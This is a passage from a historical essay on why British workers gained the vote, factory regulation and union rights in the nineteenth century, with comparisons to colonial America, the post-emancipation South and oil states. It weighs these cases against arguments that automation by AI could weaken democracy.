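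Basu and colleagues point to Chartism as a reason not to generalise from 1832. Chartism was a mass movement, with some armed risings, but it won no reform. Defenders of the fear explanation can reply that the threat was no longer credible. The middle class now had the vote and mostly sided with the government, and in 1848 tens of thousands of men in London volunteered as special constables. That reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If historians judge a threat's credibility by whether reform followed, fear will explain every outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson do have some independent evidence. Lord John Russell, a leading Whig, proposed further reform several times in the 1850s to prevent a revival of radicalism, but the Commons, facing no unrest, was not interested.

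Britain's nearest test of whether workers could win the vote by withholding their labour also came in the Chartist years. In the summer of 1842, perhaps half a million people stopped work, mainly in the cotton districts and the Potteries. The strikes began over wage cuts, but meetings in many towns resolved to stay out until the Charter became law. Troops and hunger ended the strikes within weeks. Some strikers got their wage cuts reversed, but the strikes did not win anyone the vote.

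The failure of the 1842 strike to win the vote is only limited evidence against Usmani's argument that the poor win democracy by disrupting production. Trade was so bad that year that many mill owners lost little by closing, and a strike in a boom would have hurt them more. But the railway boom of the mid-1840s greatly increased the demand for labour without bringing working men any closer to the vote.

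### Party rivalry in 1867

The next large reform came almost 20 years after Chartism collapsed, and a Conservative government passed it. Lord Palmerston, the Liberal prime minister, opposed reform, and for several years he and the Conservative leader, Lord Derby, had kept the subject out of Parliament. After Palmerston died in 1865, a new Liberal government proposed a modest extension of the vote. Conservatives and rebel Liberals defeated the proposal in 1866, and the government fell.

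Derby took office without a majority, and Benjamin Disraeli led for him in the Commons. Disraeli first proposed an even smaller reform. When it was clear this would not pass, he accepted a much wider one, which passed with Liberal votes. The United Kingdom's electorate grew from about 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and working men became the majority of voters in the towns.

The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb argued that working men got the vote because the parties were competing with each other. A politician who gives people the vote can hope for their support, and a party that expects reform anyway will want to write the rules. On her account, closely matched parties with many potential voters to compete for were enough to bring reform, without any threat from working men.

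Acemoglu and Robinson are not persuaded. They point out that the Conservatives lost the next election, and that the Act increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the boroughs but only 45 percent in the counties, where Conservatives were strong. They see the threat of disorder as the main cause. A slump had caused hardship, and the Reform League was campaigning for votes for working men. In July 1866 a crowd of its supporters broke into Hyde Park in London after the government tried to close it.

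As Acemoglu and Robinson accept, the Conservatives could have gambled on reform to win votes even though they went on to lose the election. Their point about the boroughs is also weaker than it looks, because extra voters did the Conservatives little harm in towns that Liberals already held, and Disraeli limited the number of seats that moved from the counties to the towns. The Hyde Park disturbance probably made both parties want to settle the matter quickly, but it doesn't explain why the final bill went so much further than the one the Commons had rejected a year earlier. The bill went further because Disraeli needed Liberal votes to pass it.

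Votes in Parliament also show how much parties mattered. Basu and colleagues used 300 votes on the franchise between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each MP wanted to enfranchise. In 1839, for instance, 19.4 percent of men could vote, and the Chartists petitioned to extend the vote to nearly all men. An MP who supported the petition presumably preferred a share above the midpoint, 59.2 percent. From the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberals, the Whigs' successors, wanted by this measure to enfranchise over 50 percentage points more men than comparable Conservatives did.

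The method assumes that an MP's preference stayed the same throughout his career. It is therefore good at showing lasting differences between parties, but it is poor at detecting whether a riot changed an MP's mind, so it can't rule out fear as a reason for the timing of reform.

### What the well-off stood to gain

Existing voters may also have wanted a larger electorate for their own benefit. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Lizzeri and Persico argue that politicians tend to win support through personal favours when the electorate is small, and shift towards programmes that benefit everyone when it is larger.

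Suppose a government has 100 to spend and there are ten voters. A politician can win by promising six of them favours worth 16.7 each. Spending the money on clean water would be worth 12 to every resident, but the six would prefer the favours. Voters then get only 10 each on average, and nobody knows in advance who will be among the six. If ten more people get the vote, a majority is 11, so the favours shrink to 9.1 each and clean water wins. The original ten voters now get 12 each instead of an average of 10, so they gain by sharing the vote even though nobody threatened them.

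Lizzeri and Persico think that nineteenth-century British spending fits this pattern. By 1890 local authorities accounted for over 41 percent of public spending, and much of the money went on water and sewers. But when Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2008) compared 75 boroughs in England and Wales between 1868 and 1886, they found that spending on health-related amenities was lower where the local electorate was moderately wide than where it was narrow, and higher again where it was very wide. They argue that middle-class taxpayers did not want to pay for sanitation. If so, reformers could not count on a larger electorate to make towns cleaner, at least at first.

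Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue instead, in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), that groups made rich by industry wanted political power to protect their property while landowners still controlled the state. This fits the 1832 Act well, since it gave seats to the manufacturing towns and votes to their more prosperous residents. However, in *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, Aidt and Franck found only limited support in the parliamentary votes of 1831 for the broader idea that economic modernisation led to reform. The desire to protect new wealth also doesn't easily explain the reforms of 1867 and 1884, when most of the new voters had little property.

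### Schooling, rising pay and the ability to organise

Two explanations give the value of labour a more direct role. Oded Galor and Omer Moav argue in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) that as industry came to need more skill, employers profited from educated workers and so supported public schooling. They found that MPs from areas with skill-intensive industries were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902. Their theory is mainly about schools, and extending it to the vote requires assuming that employers who wanted educated workers also became willing to share power with them.

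The order of events in Britain does not support the idea that workers got the vote because employers needed their skills. Working men in the towns got the vote in 1867, and Parliament set up a national system of elementary schools three years later. Robert Lowe, a Liberal who had fought the 1867 Act, argued that the country now had to educate the people who would be its masters. Employers' need for skill may have affected what the state provided for workers, but it is a poor explanation for why they could vote.

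There is a better case that workers got the vote because their pay was rising, since real wages had grown for decades before both the 1867 and 1884 Acts. Koppl (2024), in *On Democracy and Capitalism*, argues that wealth generally came before political liberty and made it possible. He relies on the historian Emma Griffin, who read more than 350 autobiographical writings by working people from the late eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century. She found that those who took part in politics nearly always lived in growing industrial areas, while country people were "almost never involved in political agitation".

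Griffin and Koppl argue that steadier work and higher pay made it safe and affordable to organise. Workers could buy books and learn to read. Many joined chapels outside the Church of England, where they got used to forming and expressing opinions. A farm labourer who offended the local farmers might find no other work in the village, but a mill worker could try another mill. The mill worker's better alternatives (b in the bargaining model) protected him in politics as well as at work.

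People who write their life stories are hardly typical, and Koppl is too confident that workers gained from industry right away. Hand-loom weavers also took up radical politics while their pay was collapsing, and Chartism drew its largest crowds in bad years. Perhaps distress brings out crowds, but a lasting organisation needs members who can pay dues. Many leaders of the Reform League in the 1860s came from unions of skilled, relatively well-paid craftsmen.

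Workers could also strengthen their case for the vote when nobody needed their labour. During the American Civil War (1861–1865), Lancashire's mills ran short of cotton and hundreds of thousands of people lived on relief. Many of them still supported the North, whose blockade had cut off the cotton, and there was little disorder. William Gladstone, then the Liberal finance minister, cited their conduct as a reason to give working men the vote. His argument did not rest on their bargaining power, which was close to zero at the time, or on fear, since he was impressed by their restraint. But it did depend on his view of them as respectable working people, and he might not have thought the same of people who had never had jobs.

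The farm labourers' case does not fit this explanation neatly either, because they gained the vote when their bargaining power was falling. In 1884 Gladstone's government extended the town voting rules to the countryside, which raised the electorate from about 3 million to 5 million. Farm labour had become scarcer since 1850, and a national labourers' union claimed more than 80,000 members in 1874. But farming then went into depression, and by 1884 the union had lost most of its members.

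Historians disagree about how much popular pressure there was in 1884. Acemoglu and Robinson count disorder as an important cause, whereas Basu and colleagues say the Act passed without much pressure. Aidt and Franck note that Liberal and Radical politicians organised much of the agitation, so it looks more like a party tactic than a threat from ordinary people. Liberals expected the new voters to support them, and party advantage explains the timing better than the state of the labour market.

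### War service and the 1918 Act

Just before the First World War, about 40 percent of men could not vote. The war made the old rules hard to defend. A man normally had to have lived in one place for a year to vote, so soldiers and munitions workers who had moved for the war could lose their votes. Basu and colleagues find that the war apparently persuaded most of the remaining opponents, who were mainly Conservatives, to accept votes for all men.

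The terms of the Act suggest that many MPs thought men had earned the vote by fighting. Servicemen could vote at 19 instead of 21. Conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years (Electoral Registers, *Electoral Register Timescales*). Fear of revolution is a less likely explanation for the main proposals, because an all-party conference agreed on them in January 1917, before the revolution in Russia.

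Many women had taken over men's jobs during the war, but most munitions workers were too young to gain the vote under the Act, which included only women over 30 who met a property qualification, often through their husbands. Women still made up about 40 percent of the new register, and *Electoral Register Timescales* explains that they would have outnumbered men if Parliament had admitted them at 21. *Reform Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that most MPs had accepted votes for women in principle by 1897 and that the war mainly let politicians give way with some dignity.

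War service mattered because the government needed millions of people at once and could not replace them with machines. That need is different from labour having a high market value.

### If labour lost its value

The explanations make different predictions about a country in which machines did most of the work.

| Explanation | Reform it fits best | What would happen if labour lost its value |
|---|---|---|
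| Fear of revolution | 1832 | Unrest might grow, but would matter only if the state could not suppress it cheaply |
| Party rivalry | 1867 and 1884 | Politicians would still compete for votes |
| Better public services | Possibly 1867 | Voters would still want clean water, but the state would have less reason to keep workers productive |
| Protection of new wealth | 1832 | Owners would keep their influence, and people who had only their wages would not |
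| Need for schooled workers | None closely | Employers would stop supporting mass education |
| Higher pay and steadier work | 1867 | People would find it harder to organise unless they had another income |
| War service | 1918 | Little would change until machines could replace soldiers too |

Of the explanations for why workers got the vote, only schooling and rising pay depend directly on what employers will pay for work. War service depends on the state needing people for war, and the others depend on workers' numbers, disorder, or rivalry among people who already had power.

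A recent review, von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), gives more weight to people being needed. It examines why democracies arose around the world and how AI might affect those causes. Von Knebel thinks fear of revolt is unlikely to have been the driving force. He emphasises economic growth that reduced inequality, armies that needed willing recruits, and the rising value and bargaining power of educated workers. Automation could weaken all three, so he expects it to endanger democracy.

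Von Knebel's evidence against the fear explanation is thin. He relies mostly on the weak correlation across countries between gun ownership and democracy, but the labourers of 1830 alarmed their neighbours by setting fires and gathering in large numbers, and few of them had guns. Aidt and Franck's results for 1831 are much more direct evidence, and they show that fear did influence voters. Von Knebel is probably still right that fear was not the main cause overall, given the failure of Chartism and the events of 1884 and 1918. He also sees a problem with the schooling explanation, because the benefits of mass education take decades to arrive and are spread across all employers, so no single factory owner had much reason to campaign for it.

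Inequality could make extending the vote either more or less likely. Basu and colleagues estimate that MPs from the most unequal constituencies preferred a male electorate about 10 percentage points smaller than MPs from the most equal ones did, because the well-off had more to lose from poor voters. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, however, greater inequality can force reform by making revolution more attractive. Their figures show British inequality rising until about 1871 and then falling, so the 1867 Act came close to the peak and the later Acts came during or after the decline. If AI made incomes much more unequal, the rich would have more reason to resist sharing power, and their ability to do so would depend largely on the cost of repression.

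British workers benefited politically from being needed, but mostly indirectly. Good wages helped a man rent a house that qualified him to vote, pay union dues and take part in politics without ruining himself. But they did not force Parliament to act, and the largest extensions of the vote came when party rivalry or war gave politicians their own reasons. The link from bargaining power to political influence is therefore weaker than the argument about gradual disempowerment requires, at least for winning the vote.

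Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that the vote, once granted, cannot be taken back. But before 1918, people in Britain who fell on hard times did lose it if they no longer met the property rules or went on poor relief. The 1918 Act ended the poor-relief rule and let men vote simply because they lived in a constituency. A fall in the value of labour today would therefore have to weaken people's votes in some less direct way than taking them away.

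## How law controlled machines and work, and who obtained it

In the 1830s and 1840s few factory workers could vote, and most had little hope of winning shorter hours by striking. Parliament still shortened the working day for many of them and made mill owners put guards around dangerous machinery. Other laws in those decades punished workers for striking or for leaving a job early. Laws could therefore help workers who had little bargaining power or weaken those who had more, depending on who got the laws passed.

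### The end of the old trade rules

Parliament regulated industrial work long before there were factories. Tudor statutes banned the gig mill and limited the number of looms that clothiers and weavers could keep. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 let magistrates set wages and required a seven-year apprenticeship in many trades. By 1800 many employers ignored these rules, and workers in the woollen trade pooled their money to pay lawyers to get them enforced.

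The woollen manufacturers responded by asking Parliament to scrap the rules. Parliament suspended them in 1803, kept renewing the suspension and repealed most of the rules in 1809. A Commons committee heard the workers' case in 1806, but its members worried more about the croppers' union than about the machines. In 1813 Parliament repealed the wage clauses of the 1563 statute. It repealed the apprenticeship clauses a year later, although some 300,000 people had signed petitions to keep them and only about 2,000 had signed for repeal.

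Mokyr and Nye treat industrialisation as part of the slow decline of "distributional coalitions", organised groups that use rules to secure more wealth for themselves. Apprenticeship fits that description fairly well, since it kept outsiders from entering skilled trades. But Parliament stopped protecting only some of these groups. In 1815 it passed a new Corn Law that kept up landowners' rents, and it left in force the part of the 1563 statute that punished workers for leaving before they finished a job. The croppers were still well paid in 1809, and employers still needed them to finish most cloth, but this did not win them Parliament's protection.

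### What the Factory Acts required

The first factory law, passed in 1802, limited the hours of apprentices in cotton mills and relied on magistrates to appoint visitors to check compliance. The University of Oxford's *Origins of the Factory Acts* reports that magistrates gradually appointed fewer visitors and fewer owners registered their mills. An Act of 1819 was no easier to enforce. The three Acts that followed applied only to textile mills.

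| Act | Children | Older workers | Enforcement and machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833 | None under 9. Under-13s limited to 9 hours a day and 48 a week, with some schooling | Ages 13–17 limited to 12 hours a day and 69 a week, with no night work | Four paid inspectors |
| 1844 | Minimum age lowered to 8, and hours cut to 6½ a day | Women get the same limits as ages 13–17 | Owners must fence dangerous machinery |
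| 1847 | No change | Women and ages 13–17 limited to 10 hours a day and 58 a week | No change |

None of these Acts limited the hours of men over 18. The silk trade, which depended on children more than any other branch of textiles, got weaker rules in 1833, and lace mills were exempt.

Employers had no reliable proof of a child's age before civil registration of births began in 1837, so the *Factories Act 1833* required a surgeon to certify that the child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. The Act also let inspectors enter any mill while it was running, question people on oath and make binding rules. At first, inspectors could also act as magistrates and impose fines.

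The fencing rule was the only important part of these Acts that changed the machinery itself. Rotating shafts carried power through the mill and could catch a worker's clothes or hair. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, spent years trying to get owners to fence them. In 1856 he reported that certain magistrates and manufacturers were deliberately flouting the law's intention, and he refused to revise his report (Martin 1969, *Leonard Horner*). The manufacturers had formed an association to fight the rule, and that year Parliament narrowed it to the shafts that women and young workers were likely to touch.

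### How people without votes got a hearing

The Leeds surgeon Charles Thackrah explained in 1831 why owners could not easily shorten the working day by themselves. Hutchins and Harrison's *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911) quotes his account of a large manufacturer who was behind with his orders and asked his workers to come back from dinner five minutes early. Other mills copied him, and the five minutes became ten. The longer day made cloth cheaper, so an owner who gave the full dinner hour would lose money. Thackrah thought that most owners were humane but that only a law could free them from this competition.

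The movement for a legal limit on factory hours took hold in Yorkshire in 1830. John Wood, a manufacturer who disliked the hours in his own trade, won over Richard Oastler, a Tory land steward and Anglican. Oastler then wrote a series of newspaper letters under the heading "Slavery in Yorkshire". Factory workers formed Short Time Committees to campaign for a ten-hour day. They spoke mostly about children, but they also wanted shorter hours for themselves. Adult spinners could not work without child assistants, so a ten-hour limit for the young would probably have shortened everybody's day.

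Michael Sadler, a Tory MP, introduced a ten-hours bill in 1831 and chaired a committee that collected evidence of exhaustion and injury. Some historians distrust this evidence because the campaigners chose and coached the witnesses. Even Engels thought Sadler's report was biased. Mill owners demanded a fresh inquiry, and the Commons agreed by 74 votes to 73. Workers expected the new commissioners to favour the owners. Yet the commissioners reported within about two months that children were not "free agents", that they commonly worked as long as adults, and that many suffered for it. These findings are more convincing than Sadler's because the commissioners had no wish to help his campaign.

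The idea that children were not free agents also helps to explain why Parliament limited their hours but would not fix a minimum wage for weavers. MPs who believed that adults should make their own bargains could accept that a child of nine was unable to do so.

Sadler had lost his seat by then, and the Short Time Committees sent a clergyman to recruit another Tory, Lord Ashley. The committees had forced Parliament to deal with factory hours, but they could not control what it decided. In July 1833 the Commons rejected Ashley's ten-hour limit by 238 votes to 93 and passed the government's bill instead. The government's bill was better for the youngest children than Ashley's, but owners could employ them in shifts and keep the adults working as long as before. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) argues that the Whig government acted reluctantly,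 under pressure from both the Tory reformers and the workers' committees.

### How the ten-hour day passed

Opponents of a shorter day relied on the economist Nassau Senior's 1837 claim that a mill made its whole net profit in the last hour. As a simplified example, suppose a mill runs for 11½ hours a day, sells £115 of yarn and has costs of £105. Each hour brings in £10 of sales, and the day's profit is also £10, so by Senior's reasoning a law that shortened the day by one hour would eliminate the profit.

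Senior overlooked that a mill which makes less yarn also uses less cotton. If £60 of the £105 in costs went on cotton, working an hour less each day would save about £5.20. Revenue would fall to £105 and costs to £99.80, so the mill would lose about half its profit but still make money. It would lose less if the owner paid wages by the piece.

In March 1844 the Commons could not agree on how many hours a day women and young people could work. As The Spectator reported, ministers wanted twelve hours and Ashley wanted ten. MPs voted down twelve hours by 186 to 183 and then ten hours by 188 to 181. The government brought in a new bill, and Ashley moved a clause that would have cut the day to eleven hours that October and to ten in October 1847. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, threatened to resign if it passed, and Ashley lost by 297 to 159.

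Three years later the ten-hour limit passed its final Commons vote by 151 to 88. John Fielden, the mill owner who had tried to help the weavers, led the bill because Ashley had given up his seat. In February 1847 Hansard recorded petitions in its favour from "an immense number of places". Parliament had received many petitions before, but this time Peel had split his party by repealing the Corn Laws in 1846. According to The Peel Web's *The Factory Question*, the leaders of factory reform were largely protectionists and their prominent opponents were free traders. Many Tory landowners were now glad to vote against the manufacturers who had campaigned for cheap corn. Trade was also so slack that many mills were already running for less than ten hours a day, which made the usual warnings about lost output less convincing.

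Workers won the ten-hour day when employers needed them less than usual, which is evidence against the idea that people can govern technology only while their labour is in demand. But they depended on allies whose power came from land and office. After the vote, a workers' committee thanked Ashley, Fielden and two peers in resolutions that The Peel Web reproduces. If landowners and manufacturers had not been at odds, workers would probably have waited much longer for the ten-hour day.

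### Mill owners who wanted their rivals regulated

Some of the pressure for factory law came from manufacturers. In *Factory Regulation* (1977), Howard Marvel argued that the largest mill owners obtained the 1833 Act to raise their competitors' costs. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (Jane Takes On History, 2020) summarises his case. Big mills mostly ran on steam. Smaller mills often stood on rivers, employed more children, and worked them long hours to make up time lost to droughts or floods, so a limit on children's hours would hurt the small mills most. The Reform Act of 1832 had just given the textile towns more seats in Parliament. Once inspectors began work, they penalised small mills disproportionately.

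Clark Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) reports that in 1835 the proportion of children was 50 to 200 percent higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones. Using the lowest figure, he estimates that children made up 21 percent of the workforce in water mills and 14 percent in steam mills. According to Hutchins and Harrison, the commissioners of the 1833 inquiry noted that the proposal for inspectors came mainly from manufacturers who wanted other factories to cut their hours to match their own.

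There are several problems with Marvel's explanation:

- The Act let water mills make up lost time at three hours a week, provided they did so within six months. That comes to about 78 hours, or six and a half long working days. It was a modest concession, but a strange one for rivals to include if they had written the law to harm water mills.
- Small mills may simply have broken the law more often. Cunningham describes water mills as alternating between idleness and excessive hours, so even a scrupulously fair inspector would have found more offences there.
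- Martin finds that most textile masters were hostile or ambivalent in 1833, and that approval spread, mainly among the larger firms, from the late 1840s.
- Large employers' interests had not been enough in 1808. Many would have accepted a minimum wage for weavers, according to Cunningham, because small masters were doing most of the undercutting, but Parliament refused.

Marvel's argument explains the form of the 1833 Act better than it explains why Parliament passed one. Large owners could accept a law that limited children's hours and made every mill obey it. They had no similar reason to want the ten-hour day, which restricted their own adult workforce. The economists Gary Anderson and Robert Tollison later suggested that skilled men supported the Acts to reduce competition from women and children. That motive may have contributed to the limits on women, but it fits spinners less well,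 because they hired many of the children. In 70 Lancashire mills, about half of the workers under 18 worked for other workers rather than directly for the owner.

### Enforcement

Before 1833 the law offered half of any fine to whoever reported an offence. Only the workers could see what went on inside a mill, and witnesses told Sadler's committee that nobody who informed on his employer could find another job in the district. Spinners also had a reason to keep quiet, because they earned more when their assistants stayed late. Ashley proposed heavier fines and bigger rewards. Hutchins and Harrison think the government understood the problem better, because paid inspectors did not depend on workers risking their jobs.

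The first inspectors looked unpromising. They got their jobs through political connections, and mill owners put them up and fed them. A member of one Short Time Committee described three of them as "a briefless lawyer", "a broken down merchant" and "a poor aristocrat". James Stuart, who took over the Scottish district in 1836, obstructed reform of the service for years.

Inspectors could not easily check how long each child had worked, because the machines ran for longer than the children's legal day. Many of the magistrates who heard the inspectors' cases were manufacturers. Fines were low. William Kirk of Burnley paid £3, plus £1 in costs, for employing two young people without surgeons' certificates, according to a list of prosecutions at The National Archives. A second summons against him lapsed "in consideration of the state of trade".

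Historians disagree about how well the prosecutions worked. A. E. Peacock argued in 1984 that they were successful, and *Success or failure* (Bartrip, 1985) was one of the replies. The conviction rate cannot settle the question, because inspectors avoided court when they could. Horner, for example, preferred warnings and promises, and usually prosecuted over working hours only when persuasion had failed.

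Enforcement improved because the inspectors learned where the law was weak and pressed ministers to change it. According to Cawood, Horner drafted the 1844 Act. After 1847 some owners employed women and young people in overlapping shifts, or relays, so that inspectors could not prove who had worked more than ten hours. A court allowed the practice in 1850. Parliament responded by fixing the working day from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals, which stopped the relays but gave owners an extra half-hour of work a day. Children came under the same rule in 1853. The inspectors had become one of the strongest influences on the law they enforced, although they answered to ministers and not to the workers.

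The Acts' effect on child labour is harder to judge. Nardinelli argues that the law only sped up a decline that better machinery and rising family incomes would have caused anyway. His argument is strongest for the long run. It applies less to the limits on hours, because competition between mills had been lengthening the working day.

### Prison for striking or leaving

While Parliament was beginning to regulate mills, it also banned workers from joining together to raise wages or shorten hours. Under the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, magistrates could send workers to prison for up to three months for doing so. The 1800 Act also forbade employers to combine, but they risked only a fine.

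The repeal of the Combination Acts in 1824 owed little to strikes or votes. Francis Place, a London tailor who had once lost his job for leading a strike, worked with the radical MP Joseph Hume to arrange a favourable committee and prepare its witnesses. Both men were free-traders, and Place expected unions to fade away once they were legal. But a wave of strikes followed. In 1825 Parliament allowed workers to combine only over wages and hours, and made "molesting" or "obstructing" anyone a crime, without clearly defining either word. Unions remained legal but fragile. In 1834 a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to seven years' transportation for swearing a secret oath when they formed a union.

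An individual worker could also go to prison for breaking a contract. Under the Master and Servant Act of 1823, someone who left work early or failed to turn up could get three months' hard labour, while an employer who broke the same contract faced only a civil claim. Stanziani, in *The Persistent Servant*, connects the Act with the older Statute of Artificers, whose protections for workers Parliament had repealed by 1823. Magistrates in England and Wales heard roughly 10,000 master and servant cases a year between 1858 and 1875.

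Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, studied when employers used this law. Because prosecutions and wages might affect each other, they used changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal to identify changes in demand for labour in districts that specialised in those industries. A rise in the price of iron, for instance, should have made ironworkers scarcer in iron districts without directly affecting farming districts. Prosecutions rose where demand for labour had risen, which means employers used the threat of prison more when workers had better reasons to leave.

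In 1875 Parliament ended criminal penalties for workers who broke their employment contracts. Wages then rose more in counties where prosecutions had been common, and they also began to respond more strongly to changes in the demand for labour.

The bargaining model helps to explain both results. Suppose that in a normal year, as in the earlier example, a worker's other options are worth 10, his work is worth 30 and his wage is 20. In a boom, his other options rise to 16 and his work to 36, so his wage should be 26. In a slump, they fall to 4 and 24, so his wage should be 14. A cautious worker might accept a steady 19 to avoid the low wages of a slump. But in a boom he could get 7 more by leaving, so the employer would offer the steady wage only if the law could hold the worker to it. Without the threat of prison, his pay would follow the market, averaging slightly more, at 20, but varying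 much more.

Naidu and Yuchtman interpret the law roughly as a means of enforcing contracts with lower but steadier pay. Workers may therefore have got something in return, but they did not seem to think it was a good bargain. Christopher Frank describes a long mid-century campaign against these penalties by unions, Chartists and a few radical solicitors. The wage result is less secure than the result on prosecutions, because Parliament strengthened the unions in the same year, which could also have raised wages.

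The finding on prosecutions matters more for the disempowerment argument, because when workers' labour became more valuable, employers also gained a reason to use the courts against them. Until 1875, workers could turn the value of their labour into bargaining power only as far as magistrates allowed.

### The vote came before union rights

Unions were especially insecure when working men in the towns gained the vote in 1867. That January, judges had ruled that a boilermakers' union acted in restraint of trade, and so refused to help it recover money that an official had kept. A royal commission was investigating unions after violence against non-members in Sheffield. But Parliament softened the law on employment contracts that summer, limiting prison mainly to aggravated cases, before any of the new voters had voted.

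The larger changes came after the new voters had taken part in elections. The Trade Union Act of 1871 protected union funds and declared that unions were not criminal merely because they restrained trade. On the same day, the Liberal government passed another Act that kept most picketing illegal, and the following year a judge sent London gas workers to prison for conspiracy connected with a strike. Unions questioned candidates about these laws at the 1874 election, which the Conservatives won. In 1875 Disraeli's government legalised peaceful picketing, stopped courts from treating a strike as a criminal conspiracy unless the acts involved were themselves crimes, and ended prison for most breaches of contract. In 1874 it had also extended factory regulation with an Act that raised the minimum age for part-time work from eight to ten and finally established the ten-hour day, according to a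 history blog by richardjohnbr (2011).

The timing suggests that the vote did more to win these rights than the boom of the early 1870s, when strikes were frequent and employers badly needed workers. Prosecutions for breach of contract reached about 17,000 in 1872, during the boom, and Parliament abolished the penalties in 1875, after trade had turned down. The Conservatives had little reason to please the unions except that union members could now vote. But the unions had built up their membership and funds before 1867, under laws that barely tolerated them, and without that organisation the new voters might not have pressed for the same things.

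In Usmani's account of democracy, the power to disrupt production leads to the vote. In Britain the vote also helped to secure that power, and was needed again after a court ruling weakened it. In 1901 the House of Lords, acting as the highest court, held that a railway union could be liable for the losses a strike had caused, which made almost any strike a threat to a union's savings. Parliament reversed the ruling in 1906, after an election in which the new Labour Representation Committee won 29 seats.

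## Whether political rights survive where rulers do not need people's work

British workers won the vote and used it to protect their unions, but employers and the state needed most of them throughout. Elsewhere, rulers have sometimes found other workers or another source of income. Landowners in the American colonies replaced free migrants with enslaved people. Since the 1970s, some governments have relied largely on income from oil, which takes few people to extract. Many rich countries have also stopped conscripting soldiers over the same period.

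### Votes for scarce workers in colonial America

In *Destined for Democracy?* (2017), Nikolova argues that elites may give ordinary people the vote to attract workers. She tests this on the thirteen British colonies in America, from their founding to the Revolution.

Landowners in the American colonies needed people to grow tobacco, rice and wheat for export. Nikolova explains in Good Authority's *Democracy weakens when workers have less power* (2017) that the voyage cost a typical English migrant more than half a year's income, and that even the poorest labourer could try London or Ireland instead. Families came readily to the North, where the climate was mild and they could grow wheat on free land without hired help. The South was hot and full of disease, and its tobacco and rice needed many workers. Southern landowners relied mainly on indentured servants, who worked for several years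 to pay off their passage.

Masters often broke their servants' contracts, and a servant who had crossed the Atlantic could not easily go home. The elected assemblies controlled each colony's laws and finances, so a vote gave migrants some assurance that landowners would not change the terms after they arrived. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the British reforms in a similar way, except that the threat in Britain was revolution, while the poor could put pressure on the colonies just by staying away.

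Suppose, as an invented example, that each worker produces goods worth 20. If only landowners vote, they can hold the cost of a worker down to 8, but migrants expect this and only 10 come, so the landowners make 10 × 12 = 120. If everybody votes, each worker costs 12, but 20 come and the landowners make 20 × 8 = 160, so they gain by sharing the vote. Once they can buy enslaved workers, who have no choice about coming, they no longer need the extra migrants and do better by narrowing the vote again.

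In an earlier account of the research, Nikolova says she measured voting rights by counting the restrictions in force in each colony, such as requirements to own land, earn a certain income or belong to a particular religion. She used the Black share of the population as a proxy for the supply of labour, since planters with many enslaved workers no longer had a shortage. Her proxy for inequality was the share of people without land.

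By her account, even indentured servants and men without property could vote in the early South. Towards 1700, conditions in England improved, fewer servants came, and planters could buy more enslaved Africans. The southern colonies then went from some of the loosest voting rules to the strictest. In the North, where slavery had little effect on the supply of labour, the rules hardly changed.

Colonies with few women, which could not count on births to supply workers, also had fewer restrictions on voting. By Nikolova's figures, men outnumbered women almost five to one in Virginia in 1624, and the colony restricted voting only by sex and age. Eighteenth-century Connecticut had almost two men for every woman and required voters to own land, pay taxes, be of good character and have no felony conviction. The early South's wide franchise is hard to explain without the shortage of workers, because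 land there was very unequally held, which many theories treat as an obstacle to democracy.

However, thirteen colonies are a small sample, and counting restrictions gives a religious test the same weight as a land requirement. The timing in Virginia also fits the argument poorly. Its assembly limited the vote to landowners and householders in 1670, when only about one Virginian in twenty was enslaved, and complained that freed servants caused disturbances at elections. Nikolova notes that settlers had begun to live longer by then, which eased the labour shortage a little. But fear of poor and discontented men seems to explain the law at least as well.

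This pattern did not hold after independence. Southern states gave nearly all white men the vote, South Carolina in 1810 and Virginia in 1851, while enslaved people did most of the plantation work. Planters relied on poorer white men to serve in militias and slave patrols, and wanted their support for slavery.

### Needed but without rights

By the American Revolution, about two in five Virginians were enslaved. The plantations could not have run without them, but they had no political rights. The need for their labour had helped the early migrants only because they were free to stay in England.

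Freedom to leave did not always win workers the vote either. When slavery ended in the British Caribbean in the 1830s, planters badly needed workers who could now leave, so by Nikolova's argument the planters should have offered them the vote. The political scientist Jack Paine finds that European settlers in Africa, the British Caribbean and Latin America usually formed a landowning class that resisted a wider franchise, and that some colonies disbanded their legislatures. Jamaica's assembly gave up its powers after a rebellion in 1865. Its planters preferred direct rule from London to the prospect of a mostly Black electorate.

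Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, but most later lost it, even though cotton growers still depended on their work. Between 1890 and 1908, after years of violence against Black voters, southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and similar rules to keep them from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, although nearly half its people were Black. Their numbers and the value of their labour did not protect them once the federal government stopped enforcing their rights.

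These cases weaken the claim that rulers share power with people they need. Landowners who could coerce workers, or get a distant government to rule for them, generally did so rather than share power.

### What oil does to democracy

Oil states offer a test of the opposite situation, where a ruler has plenty of money and little use for most people's work. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) traces the modern idea of the rentier state to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government receiving large payments from abroad could expand without taxing its citizens and use the money to buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers reversed the American revolutionaries' slogan to "no representation without taxation".

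*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) describes several ways oil wealth could weaken democracy. People who pay little tax may make fewer demands on the government. Oil money can also pay for patronage and security forces, and it lets a government keep business and civic groups dependent on the state. Because oil employs so few people, a country can grow rich without most of its population moving into the skilled jobs that would give them bargaining power. Ross also quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who disputed the tax explanation because he found that heavy taxation in the region had provoked revolts but no pressure for democracy.

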